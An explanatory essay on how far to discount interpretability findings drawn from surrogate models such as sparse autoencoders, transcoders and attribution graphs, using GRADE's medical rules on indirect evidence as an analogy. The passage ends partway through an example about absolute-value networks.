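# How far to discount interpretability evidence that comes from replacement models and other surrogates

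## What researchers study when they replace part of a network with an approximation

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network turns its inputs into its outputs. The parts of a large network are hard to interpret directly, so researchers often train a simpler model to imitate the network, or some piece of it, and study that model instead. The simpler model is called a surrogate here, and the network it imitates is the original network. Findings from a surrogate can be used to argue that the original network is safe, even though the evidence comes from a different model. Medicine has a similar problem. Doctors often have to rely on studies of slightly different patients, or studies that measured bone density instead of fractures. Under GRADE, a system for rating medical evidence, raters lower the rating when the studies don't match the question. How much to discount evidence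 from surrogates depends partly on what surrogates are and how much they differ from the original network.

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model the company released in October 2024, completes "36+59=" with 95. They used an attribution graph, a map of influences inside a surrogate. The graph showed several parallel paths. One path handles only last digits. In it, a unit that is active for "something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9" feeds units for sums ending in 5. Other paths carry only the rough size of the numbers and lead to a unit for sums near 92, and the paths together yield 95.

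These units, however, belong to the surrogate, not to Haiku. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint report by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, cite other work with evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs of the same task show lookup tables and do not seem to recover the helix. They attribute this to training, which rewards the surrogate for preserving information but not geometry, so it can "shatter" a smooth structure into many separate units.

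So is the lookup table a finding about Haiku or about its approximation? Probably some of each. Ameisen and colleagues give a short argument that some intermediate step has to exist in both. Suppose a unit adds up its inputs and switches on when the total is above zero. If it is on for 1+4 and for 2+3, the two totals together are positive; but the same four numbers also make up 1+3 and 2+4, so at least one of those totals is positive too, and the unit is on for a wrong sum. No single unit of this kind can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. That holds for the network's own neurons as much as for the surrogate's units. It leaves open what form the intermediate step takes in Haiku, and the lookup table is the surrogate's version of it. (The version has some grip on the original: when the researchers suppressed the units for the 6, Haiku answered 98.)

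### Activations, neurons and sparse autoencoders

A language model of the usual kind, a transformer, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a long list of numbers. Every layer adds something to that list. Researchers call the numbers at any point in the network activations, and the running list for a token its residual stream. In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, slightly simplified, one layer is two additions:

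x_mid = x + attention(x, earlier tokens)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The attention step moves information from one token to another, while the MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. The MLP multiplies the token's list of numbers by a matrix, passes each result through a simple nonlinear function to get the outputs of its neurons, and multiplies those outputs by a second matrix. After the last layer, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token and turns the logits into probabilities.

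The texts that most activate a single MLP neuron often have little in common, which makes it hard to interpret the network one neuron at a time. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes each concept as a direction in activation space, and the activation vector as the sum of those directions, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present. A space can have only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. With more concepts than that, some directions overlap, and reading one concept also picks up a little of the concepts whose directions overlap with it. This interference is rare enough to tolerate if most concepts are absent most of the time. Shi and colleagues add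 that neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, if the concepts' directions are perpendicular but not aligned with the neurons. In either case, researchers would have to look for directions, which nobody knows in advance.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to learn them. It takes in an activation vector x and tries to give the same vector back, by way of a much longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero:

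z = f(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, use this pair of equations, in other letters, for the whole family of surrogates discussed here. E is the encoder matrix and D the decoder matrix; b and c are constants that training also sets. The function f keeps z from going negative. It may cut off everything below zero (ReLU) or everything below a learned threshold (JumpReLU), or keep only the k largest entries (top-k). Each entry of z is a feature, and z is often 32 times as long as x or longer. In the plain version, training minimizes

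‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term adds up the sizes of the active features, which penalizes using many of them, and λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Top-k doesn't need this penalty because it directly limits the number of active features.

A trained SAE's features are numbered but have no names. To name one, a person or a language model looks at the texts that activate it most and writes a label. This step introduces errors that the equations don't measure. Addition is about the cleanest test there is, because researchers can check a feature against every pair of two-digit numbers, yet Ameisen and colleagues report that they still made many mistakes when they labelled from example texts alone. For instance, they mistook the "6 plus 9" feature for a "sums ending in 5" feature. They ask how much worse the problem must be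 for features that represent dozens of subtly different kinds of refusal.

### Transcoders and what they put in place of the MLP

An SAE describes what an activation vector contains at one point. It is no help with how the network got from there to the next point, because between an SAE feature before an MLP and one after it lie a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Transcoders deal with this by changing the target. A transcoder has the same two equations as an SAE, but it takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output. Dunefsky and colleagues train theirs to minimize

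‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output. The gain is that the link between two features becomes a simple product. If feature i sits in an earlier layer and feature j in a later one, the direct contribution of i to j on a given token is

z_i × (d_i · e_j)

where d_i is the decoder vector of i and e_j the encoder vector of j. Only z_i depends on the text. The dot product stays the same for every input, so one can study it without running the network at all.

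Transcoder features are about as easy to interpret as SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M, a small open language model, without knowing which kind each feature was. They judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable. However, an SAE decomposes activations that the original network actually has, while a transcoder computes an MLP's output in its own way, which may differ from the network's. This difference matters when the features are used as evidence, and comparing how interpretable they are does not detect it.

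The surrogate behind the addition graph is a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which goes a step further. Its features at layer ℓ take their input from the residual stream at that layer, but they contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here a(ℓ) holds the feature activations at layer ℓ, and ŷ(ℓ) is the reconstruction of that layer's MLP output y(ℓ). Ameisen and colleagues train all layers together to minimize the sum over layers of ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² plus a penalty of λ · tanh(c · ‖D_i‖ · a_i) for every feature i, where D_i concatenates that feature's decoder vectors and c is a chosen constant. The tanh function levels off as a feature becomes more active, so the total penalty is close to a count of active features. They trained CLTs of up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer research network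 called 18L, and of up to 30 million for Haiku.

Letting a feature act on many layers, as a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) does, makes explanations shorter. On one analogy prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with ordinary per-layer transcoders. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer version produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, each activating the next, which the CLT combined into features at layer 1. The CLT graph is much easier to read but may be less accurate. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforce each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph shows none of this. If the original network does the same, then by the researchers' own account the CLT is wrong about the mechanism, however well it predicts the outputs.

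### From a replacement model to an attribution graph

With a transcoder for every MLP layer, researchers can replace all the MLPs at once. The resulting replacement model runs the original network's attention layers as usual but uses transcoder features in place of the MLPs. This is a demanding test because the transcoders were trained only on activations from the original network. In the replacement model, later layers receive the output of earlier transcoders, including their errors, which can accumulate.

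Because of that buildup, researchers draw their graphs from a local replacement model instead of the full replacement model. They build a new local model for each prompt in the following steps.

1. Run the original network on the prompt and record its attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one), its normalization factors (the numbers by which it rescales activations) and every MLP output.
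2. Put the transcoders in place of the MLPs, and hold attention patterns and normalization factors fixed at the recorded values.
3. At every layer and token, add an error term equal to the true MLP output minus the transcoders' reconstruction.

On that prompt, the local replacement model now has exactly the same activations and outputs as the original network. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. They say an exact match does not guarantee that the two models use the same mechanisms. Using the same mechanisms is called mechanistic faithfulness, and researchers test for it by perturbing both models in the same way and comparing how they respond.

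Fixing attention and normalization has a technical purpose. The only nonlinearity left is the threshold of each feature, so everything between one feature and another is plain multiplication and addition. An attribution graph writes this out. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms (now called error nodes) and the candidate output tokens. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

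A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of the source and w(s→t) adds up all the linear routes between the two, through the residual stream and through the fixed attention. The input to any feature, before its threshold, is the sum of the edges that arrive at it. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. They affect the rest of the graph, and the graph contains no account of where they came from.

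When researchers hold attention fixed, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the network moved it. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the B option but doesn't show how the network recognized 1945 as correct, because that step works through attention. They write that in many such cases their graphs are "essentially useless".

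A published diagram simplifies the network even further. About a hundred features are active at each token, and the graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges, so researchers prune it. With the default settings, pruning keeps about a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. Researchers then group similar features by hand into "supernodes" and draw those. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the network's behaviour these diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features for "this is a math problem".

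The technique is no longer limited to one company. Hanna and colleagues published an open-source library that builds such graphs from a single prompt, and the PyPI page for *circuit-tracer* lists ready-made transcoders for open models with up to 27 billion parameters.

### Reconstruction and replacement

When people say that a surrogate "matches" a network, they may mean reconstruction or replacement. Researchers test reconstruction one layer at a time, by giving the surrogate the original network's activations and checking whether its output is close to the layer's real output. To test replacement, they put the substitutes into the network together, so that they take one another's outputs as input, and check whether the whole network still behaves similarly.

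The standard measure of reconstruction is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = average of ‖y − ŷ‖² ÷ average of ‖y − ȳ‖²

with ȳ as the average activation vector. A perfect surrogate scores 0, and one that outputs ȳ every time scores 1. Not every "normalized error" in the literature is an FVU. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, for example, divide by the average of ‖y‖², which includes the length of the average vector as well as the variation around it. Their number therefore comes out lower than the FVU unless the average happens to be zero. If the average vector accounted for half of the squared length, an error of 10% on their scale would be an FVU of 20%. Percentages from two papers are not comparable until one has checked the denominator.

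For replacement one compares the probabilities that the two models give to the next token. If P is the original network's distribution and Q the replacement model's, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = sum over tokens of P(token) × log(P(token) ÷ Q(token))

The KL divergence is zero when the two models give every token the same probability, and it grows as the replacement model gives too little probability to tokens the original network favours. Top-1 agreement is a cruder measure, the share of prompts on which both models rank the same token first. The two measures can disagree about which replacement model is closer to the original. For example, if there are only two candidate tokens, and the original gives them probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 while the replacement gives 0.49 and 0.51, the top tokens differ but the divergence is below 0.001 (with natural logarithms). If the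 original gives 0.98 and 0.02 and the replacement gives 0.51 and 0.49, the top token is the same but the divergence is about 0.58, several hundred times as large. Someone worried about a rare but dangerous output should care more about the divergence, because top-1 agreement depends only on which token ranks first.

Neither number says how much of a particular attribution graph rests on error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues have two scores for that, and both start in the same way. Take the absolute value of every edge, then scale the edges arriving at each node so that they add up to 1. The influence of one node on another is the total strength of all paths between them, where the strength of a path is the product of its edges. With the scaled edges in a matrix A, the influences are the entries of

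B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that flows from the input tokens through features, rather than starting at error nodes. The completeness score is the average fraction of each node's direct input that comes from nodes other than error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output.

A graph with a single feature is enough to see the difference. Say the feature gets 0.8 of its input from the prompt and 0.2 from an error node. The output gets 0.7 of its input from the feature, 0.1 straight from the prompt and 0.2 from another error node. Following every path back from the output gives:

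| Path to the output | Strength | Starts at |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt → output | 0.10 | prompt |
| Prompt → feature → output | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | prompt |
| Error node → output | 0.20 | error |
| Error node → feature → output | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | error |

The replacement score is 0.10 + 0.56 = 0.66. For completeness, the output and the feature each get 0.8 of their input from non-error nodes. The output has weight 1 and the feature has weight 0.7, so completeness is (1 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8) ÷ 1.7 = 0.80. The difference comes from the 0.14 in the last row. Completeness counts the feature's whole contribution to the output as explained, because it comes from a feature, and counts the feature's own input from the error node separately. The replacement score traces that error input through the feature to the output, so it counts the 0.14 as unexplained.

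The completeness and replacement scores differ more on longer chains. If a path has four steps and every node on it gets a fifth of its input from errors, completeness is 0.80 but the replacement score is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. Real graphs show the same pattern. For one prompt about patent examiners, the 18L graph had nearly the same completeness with a CLT (0.80) as with per-layer transcoders (0.78), but the replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. Readers who want to know whether an explanation reaches from the input to the output need the replacement score, and a paper that reports only completeness gives them the more favorable figure.

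Both scores use absolute values, so opposing influences do not cancel. If a feature receives +10 and −10 from other features and +1 from an error node, its net input of 1 is due entirely to the error, but the scores attribute 20/21 of the influence to the other features. The scores also depend on which version of the graph is used. Ameisen and colleagues count pruned nodes as errors, so on one acronym prompt completeness fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses the versions of the scores from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts such graphs, and these credit only features that someone has put into a group. A reported "completeness" may therefore describe a full graph, a pruned one or a hand-picked one.

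Researchers also cannot infer these scores from the reconstruction error. Der and colleagues compared several SAE designs on 300 conversations, and the design with the best replacement and completeness scores had a slightly worse reconstruction error than the plainest design (0.167 against 0.162). When Lindsey and colleagues added a direct linear connection to per-layer transcoders for GPT-2, a small older language model, the reconstruction error fell but the replacement score did not improve. Training the transcoders further on the network's final output lowered the KL divergence, but it did not improve the replacement score either.

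### How large the gap is

Ameisen and colleagues report a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%, averaged over layers, for their largest CLT on 18L, which had 10 million features, with 88 active on an average token. On Haiku, which people actually used, unlike 18L, the best CLT had three times as many features (30 million, with 235 active), but its error was nearly twice as large, at 21.7%.

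When the researchers ran the largest 18L CLT as a full replacement model, its most likely next token matched the original network's on 50% of test prompts. The prompts came from a public collection of text, and the researchers kept only tokens that 18L predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to exclude what they call "boring" tokens. This filter removes near-certain tokens, which a substitute would match easily, but also tokens that the network got wrong, where a substitute might well have agreed less often. The 50% therefore describes moderately hard tokens that the network gets right. Agreement over all text could be higher or lower, though higher seems likelier because much ordinary text is predictable. The 18L figure also should not be applied to Haiku, where the reconstruction error is larger.

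None of this shows up on the addition prompt itself. The local replacement model for "36+59=" gives 95 exactly the same probability as Haiku does, but it would do so with any CLT, even an untrained one, because the error terms supply whatever the CLT misses. The match is therefore no evidence for the lookup table. Evidence has to come from how little of the graph depends on error nodes, and from what happens in Haiku when researchers intervene on the parts that the graph identifies.

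## How GRADE rates down indirect evidence

Deciding how much to discount a conclusion that rests on a surrogate takes judgement, because the discount can't be calculated directly from a reconstruction error or a replacement score. In medicine, raters make a similar judgement using GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). An informal group began developing the system in 2000, and more than 120 organizations now endorse or use it.

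None of the GRADE papers discussed below deals with neural networks. According to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, the system's developers discourage "modified GRADE approaches" even within medicine. Anyone who borrows the rules for interpretability is therefore arguing by analogy and shouldn't call the result a GRADE rating.

### Levels of certainty and reasons for rating down

GRADE users rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. The rating expresses how sure they are that the true effect lies on one side of a chosen threshold or inside a chosen range. They rate each outcome separately, because the same trials can be good evidence that a drug prevents strokes and poor evidence about how often it causes bleeding. The levels are not probabilities, and reviewers often convey them by their choice of verb. *Effects of Remote Patient Monitoring on Health Care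 Utilization* reproduces a scheme in which reviewers write that a treatment with an important effect "increases" an outcome if certainty is high, "probably increases" it if moderate and "may increase" it if low. If certainty is very low, they write only that they are uncertain.

The starting level of certainty depends on the design of the studies. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025), part of a seven-paper series on the essentials of GRADE, starts randomised trials at high and observational studies at low. Observational studies start low because patients who get a treatment may differ from those who don't in ways that affect their health, and statistical adjustment may not remove the whole difference. The series drops the low start where this problem doesn't arise. For example, one study without a control group followed more than 97,000 people after an outpatient colonoscopy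 and found 1.64 hospital admissions for bleeding and 0.85 for a perforated bowel per 1,000 people within 30 days. Hardly anyone has these problems in a given month without a colonoscopy, so the study still provides high-certainty evidence about the harms.

From the starting level, raters can move the evidence down for five reasons:

- risk of bias, meaning flaws in the design or conduct of the studies that could push their results in one direction
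- imprecision, when there is too little data to narrow down the effect
- inconsistency, when studies disagree and nobody can explain why
- indirectness, when the studies don't match the question
- publication bias, when studies with unwelcome results have probably gone unpublished.

A serious problem usually lowers the rating by one level and a very serious one by two. Observational evidence can also be rated up if the effect is large, if it grows with the dose, or if the remaining biases would have worked against the effect the studies found. Some checklists for risk of bias include items that belong under indirectness or imprecision, and Guyatt and colleagues warn that raters who use them may count the same flaw twice.

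### Comparing the studies with the question

The next paper in the series, *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025), defines indirectness as a mismatch between the question of interest and the best current evidence. (It does not cover an older use of the word, for comparing drugs A and B through separate trials of each against drug C.) To find mismatches, raters first split the question into population, intervention, comparison and outcome (PICO). They then compare these elements with the studies as the investigators actually carried them out. If a trial was meant to cover all kinds of patients but enrolled only low-risk ones, it is direct evidence about low-risk patients.

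For each substantial difference between the target and the studies, raters judge how likely it is that the size of the effect would also differ substantially. The more likely that is, the stronger the case for rating down. A difference alone does not lower the rating, so raters who have no reason to think that a drug works differently in women can apply trials done mostly in men to women without rating down.

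This judgement is hard because the data that would settle it are missing. If some trials enrolled old people and others young people, raters can compare the results, and GRADE treats any difference as inconsistency. If all the trials enrolled young people and the question is about old people, raters have to reason from biological mechanisms or from similar conditions, which Guyatt and colleagues describe as less secure.

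They also indicate how often a mismatch in each element should lead to rating down:

| Element | Example of a mismatch | Likelihood of rating down |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Trials in adults, question about children | Low |
| Intervention | Many patients in the trial stopped taking the drug | Intermediate |
| Comparison | Trial against a placebo when an effective treatment exists | Substantial |
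| Outcome | Trial measured bone density, question about fractures | High |

These likelihoods come from experience with medical trials. Relative effects are usually similar across populations, but treatments that improve a laboratory measurement have often had disappointing results in trials that measured patients' health outcomes. Researchers can apply the same test to neural networks by analogy, but they would need separate evidence to estimate the likelihoods.

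Even for population, the table gives only a tendency. In 2020 and 2021, randomised trials showed that certain antibody treatments (casirivimab with imdevimab, and sotrovimab alone) reduced deaths from Covid-19, and the World Health Organization recommended them. Then the omicron variants became dominant. No trials had tested the treatments in patients infected with the new variants, but in the laboratory the antibodies neutralised these variants much less well. The WHO panel concluded that the original trials were now only very indirect evidence, because the population had changed in the one respect that the treatment depended on, and it recommended strongly against the treatments.

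Indirect evidence can also be the best available evidence. One group of reviewers wanted to estimate how much mechanical heart valves, which require long-term blood thinners, increase bleeding in dialysis patients compared with biological valves. The studies that compared the valves directly were observational and gave very low certainty, so the reviewers used five randomised trials that compared warfarin, a blood thinner, with placebo in other patients. Bleeding was about three times as frequent with warfarin (rate ratio 2.99, 95% confidence interval 1.46 to 6.13). The reviewers rated this evidence down one level because the patients differed, which left it at moderate certainty, two levels above the direct evidence.

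Whether evidence is direct also depends on who is using it. A trial in Norway, Poland and Sweden randomly assigned more than 84,000 people to receive an invitation to a screening colonoscopy or no invitation. Many of those invited never came; in Poland, only 33% did. The invitation reduced the risk of colorectal cancer by 18%, or about 2 cases per 1,000 people over ten years. For a health ministry deciding whether to set up a screening programme, this estimate is close to direct, because some people will ignore the ministry's invitations too. For a patient deciding whether to have the colonoscopy, it is indirect and probably too low. An analysis of the Norwegian participants estimated a reduction of 45%, or about 6 cases per 1,000, for people who attend screening. This estimate is more direct but has a higher risk of bias, so a rater who prefers it may avoid rating down a level for indirectness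 but have to rate down a level for risk of bias.

### When the direction of the mismatch is known

Sometimes raters know which way a mismatch pushed the result. Guyatt and colleagues discuss trials comparing sunitinib with interferon-alfa for kidney cancer. Patients whose cancer progressed on interferon-alfa could switch to sunitinib or a related drug. The trials are direct evidence about a policy of starting with interferon-alfa and switching when it fails, but indirect evidence about the two drugs on their own, because some patients in the interferon-alfa group also took sunitinib.

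Sunitinib and the related drugs came out ahead of interferon-alfa, with a relative survival of 1.3 (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 1.5), even though some of the interferon-alfa group later received the same kind of drug. Without switching, the gap would only have been wider, so the mismatch doesn't threaten the conclusion that sunitinib is better, and Guyatt and colleagues see no need to lower the rating. If the two groups had survived equally long, nobody could tell whether interferon-alfa was as good as sunitinib or whether the later sunitinib had rescued the patients who switched, and with many switchers the evidence would deserve a lower rating. *GRADE concept 4*, an earlier paper on this kind of mismatch, likewise has raters consider how many patients in the comparison group received the treatment and how large the effect appears to be.

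The argument supports a conclusion about which drug is better, but not the use of 1.3 as an estimate of how much better, because switching presumably hid part of the difference.

Knowing which way indirect evidence is biased can also weaken a claim. Reviewers of burosumab, a drug for an inherited disorder that lowers phosphate levels, wanted to compare it with conventional treatment but found only a trial against placebo. They treated the difference from placebo as the largest advantage burosumab could have over conventional treatment, and rated every outcome down by one level. The mismatch makes the drug look better, and knowing the maximum benefit doesn't establish that there is any benefit.

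Applying the sunitinib argument to interpretability surrogates would require evidence that their errors run in only one direction. In the addition graph they seem to run in both, because the helix is missing and the form of the lookup table may come from the surrogate. To keep the full rating for a particular claim, someone would have to show that both kinds of error could only have made the finding harder to obtain.

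### Surrogate outcomes

In medicine, a surrogate outcome is a measurement that stands in for something patients care about, as blood pressure does for strokes and blood glucose does for the complications of diabetes. Surrogate outcomes and transcoders both raise the question of whether a result on the substitute would hold for the real thing, although a transcoder is a model of an MLP layer and a surrogate outcome isn't a model of the patient. Using a surrogate outcome is the mismatch that most often leads raters to lower the rating of evidence, and the one for which they most often consider lowering it by two levels.

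How many levels to take off depends on how likely a change in the measurement is to bring a change in the outcome. Guyatt and colleagues use the example of end-stage kidney disease, which disturbs how the body handles calcium and phosphate and can lead to fractures and heart attacks. Early studies of new treatments measured calcium and phosphate. A drug could correct these levels in the blood without making bones any stronger, so Guyatt and colleagues take off two levels. Bone density is more closely related to fractures, and calcium deposits in the coronary arteries are more closely related to heart attacks. These measurements may be better predictors, so taking off one level may be enough.

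Evidence from randomised trials without other problems starts at high certainty. Rating it down two levels makes it low, so reviewers would write that a drug which improves calcium and phosphate "may" reduce fractures. Evidence that a drug improves bone density is rated down only one level, to moderate, so they would write that the drug "probably" reduces fractures. The difference depends on what the raters believe about the steps between the measurement and the fracture. There is no formula for this, and two careful raters could disagree.

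The earlier guidance, which MAGICapp's *How to rate indirectness* reprints, describes a three-week relaxation course that reduced disruptive behaviour in people with learning disabilities three months later. The reviewers wanted to know about nine months or more, and some other behavioural treatments had shown early benefits that were gone by six months. The guidance concludes that one could argue for rating the evidence down by either one level or two.

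Indirectness can also combine with other problems. A review of two procedures for a narrowed mitral valve set out to compare patients' long-term symptoms of heart failure, but no eligible trial had measured them, so the reviewers used the area of the valve opening at 30 months instead. Across six trials with 458 patients, the difference was 0.13 cm², with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.35 cm². The reviewers rated the evidence down from high to very low, taking off one level each for indirectness, imprecision and inconsistency. In their summary table they called the outcome "heart failure symptoms as inferred from mitral valve area", so that readers would see the inference along with the result.

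Raters could replace these judgements with a calculation, using numerical assumptions about how a change in the surrogate outcome carries over to the real one to estimate the likely effect on patients. Guyatt and colleagues mention this idea but leave it out of Core GRADE because they think it would add little rigour and make conclusions only marginally sounder.

Their own example of bone density shows how useful a calculation can be when there is data for it. On December 19, 2025, months after the paper came out, the FDA (2025), the US drug regulator, accepted bone density at the hip as a validated surrogate outcome for trials of osteoporosis drugs in postmenopausal women at risk of fracture. The University of Sheffield's *Breakthrough set to accelerate osteoporosis drug development* reports that the evidence came from a project that analysed 52 randomised trials. Researchers on the project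 also calculated a surrogate threshold effect, the smallest gain in density over placebo that would let them predict fewer fractures. In *Treatment-Related Changes in Total Hip Bone Mineral Density Are Applicable to Trials* (2025), they extended the result to trials of different designs and to drugs that work in different ways.

This doesn't refute Guyatt and colleagues, who were writing about models that start from assumptions, whereas the osteoporosis researchers estimated the relationship from trials. A rater today could reasonably take nothing off for hip density in these women, although the case for taking off a level in other patients, such as those with kidney disease, has changed little. Validation of this kind is slow. The FDA's decision came twelve years after the project started, and IFP's *Proxy Praxis* notes that bone density is still the only surrogate outcome to complete the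 agency's programme for such measurements.

### Evidence from mathematical models

Some of the evidence that health agencies use comes from mathematical models, such as simulations of an epidemic or of the long-term effects of cancer screening. *GRADE Guidelines 30* (Brozek, Canelo-Aybar and colleagues, 2021) sets out how to rate this evidence. The paper grew out of a workshop with specialists in fields from toxicology to health economics, and it covers models ranging from a single multiplication to dozens of equations. It distinguishes mechanistic models, which represent causes, from empirical models, which predict outcomes from input data, and allows for hybrids. A transcoder is an odd case under this distinction because researchers train it as an empirical model and then interpret its features as a mechanism.

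Before looking at any actual model, researchers describe the ideal target model for their decision: the population, the interventions or exposures, the outcomes, and how these are related. They then compare real models with that description. Brozek and colleagues warn that without that description, the available data may determine what goes into the model and how it works, rather than the problem the model is supposed to address.

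Raters then apply the usual GRADE headings. Under risk of bias, they consider the model's credibility, including its structure, its calibration and whether anyone has validated it. They also consider the evidence for its inputs, and rate it no higher than the evidence for the weakest important input. If the results are sensitive to three inputs, two with high certainty and one with low, the rating across the inputs is low. Modellers can find out which inputs matter by changing one at a time and seeing how far the results move. An input that hardly affects the results doesn't lower the rating, however poor the evidence for it.

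In this scheme, a model can be indirect because its inputs may not fit the ideal target model or because its outputs may not fit the decision. Suppose a panel wants to know how many breast cancer deaths screening would prevent among women in their fifties. One model predicts that number but takes its tumour growth rates from women in their seventies, so its outputs are direct but one of its inputs isn't. Another uses growth rates from the right women but has indirect outputs, because it predicts only how many tumours screening would detect. Brozek and colleagues want raters to assess inputs and outputs separately, because a model that predicts the right quantity can look direct while relying on data from a different population. They add that confidence may have to be lower when people understand the modelled system too poorly to judge how direct the model is.

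A surrogate in interpretability can have two similar mismatches, though Brozek and colleagues don't make the comparison. Researchers may have trained it on activations from texts unlike those the safety claim concerns, and its features and graphs may describe something other than the behaviour in the claim. Its reconstruction error is harder to classify. Raters could treat it as poor credibility, which falls under risk of bias, or as indirectness, but they should count it only once.

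Researchers can run a surrogate and its original network on the same prompt and compare them as often as they like, whereas epidemiologists can't rerun an epidemic to check their simulation. Poor validation is therefore harder to excuse in a surrogate than in most of the models that Brozek and colleagues had in mind.

Brozek and colleagues offered an outline and promised details later. The list of official papers in GRADEpro's *GRADE Guidelines*, which may be incomplete, now runs to number 45, but it includes no title on surrogate outcomes and no general follow-up on modelled evidence. Holger Schünemann, who chairs the GRADE Working Group, presented a "more analytical and structured approach" to rating indirectness in a September webinar, Cochrane's *Evaluating indirectness when rating the certainty of evidence using GRADE* (2026). The advertised topics were the four PICO elements and comparisons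 through a third treatment, and did not include mathematical models.

Reviewers have handled indirectness differently when rating models. In *Presymptomatic, asymptomatic and post-symptomatic transmission of SARS-CoV-2*, Mugglestone, Ratnaraja and colleagues (2022) rated all modelling studies down by at least one level for indirectness, because they judged that models estimate the risk of transmission less directly than studies of actual infections do. They considered further deductions case by case. They gave these studies no overall GRADE rating because, in their view, nobody had validated a way to do so.

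*Benefits and harms of annual, biennial, or triennial breast cancer mammography screening* started each model at the level of its weakest main input, then used one set of questions about the model's credibility to judge risk of bias and another about its relevance to judge indirectness. A model that closely fits the question therefore loses nothing for indirectness, whereas under the rule that Mugglestone and colleagues used, it would lose a level for being a model.

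## The view that every finding on a surrogate should start with a discount

One could treat surrogates as Mugglestone and colleagues treated modelling studies, and rate down any claim about a network that rests on a transcoder or attribution graph unless someone gives a reason not to. None of the researchers discussed below mentions GRADE or proposes this rule, but much of what they found supports it.

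### Many algorithms for one function

Two programs can sort the same list by different steps, so matching outputs don't show that two mechanisms are the same. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, starts from the sorting example and asks why a transcoder should learn the same steps as the MLP it imitates. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that an attribution graph explains the substitute model, and explains the original only if the substitute is faithful to it.

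In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations can fit one behaviour in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It contained 85 subnetworks that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, about 536 readings of the neurons as logic gates fitted each subnetwork, for a total of 45,543 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. Both algorithms the researchers tried also passed a stricter test, in which a candidate algorithm and the network have to respond alike when someone changes their intermediate values.

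The counts rose steeply with the size of the network and fell when the researchers trained one network on several tasks. Language models are far larger and do far more tasks, so nobody can carry the counts over to them. All the explanations were also about the original network. An explanation based on a surrogate can be wrong in another way, because the original network may not contain the surrogate's mechanism.

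Researchers still infer from similar outputs that a surrogate works the same way as the original. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) compares circuits in language models of four sizes and finds one kind of circuit absent from the smallest. Because the replacement model for that size agreed with the original on 98.7% of tokens, the paper rules out a poor surrogate as the reason. But the replacement model could produce the same tokens without that circuit even if the original has it. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaces all 32 MLPs of an image generator with transcoders. The pictures keep their composition and style but lose fine detail, and the paper concludes that the transcoders are "sufficiently faithful for circuit analysis". The pictures are good evidence that the transcoders pass on most of the information, but much weaker evidence that the intermediate steps match the original's.

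### What training rewards

This matters because training doesn't push a transcoder towards the network's own steps. It penalizes only reconstruction error and active features, and neither penalty depends on how the network reached its output. Olah thinks researchers, himself included, underestimated the significance of moving from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE whose features are interpretable and account for the activations may be awkward to use, but it won't mislead. A transcoder can have interpretable features and low error yet still compute the answer differently from the network.

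His example is a network that takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. Two neurons for each number are enough:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

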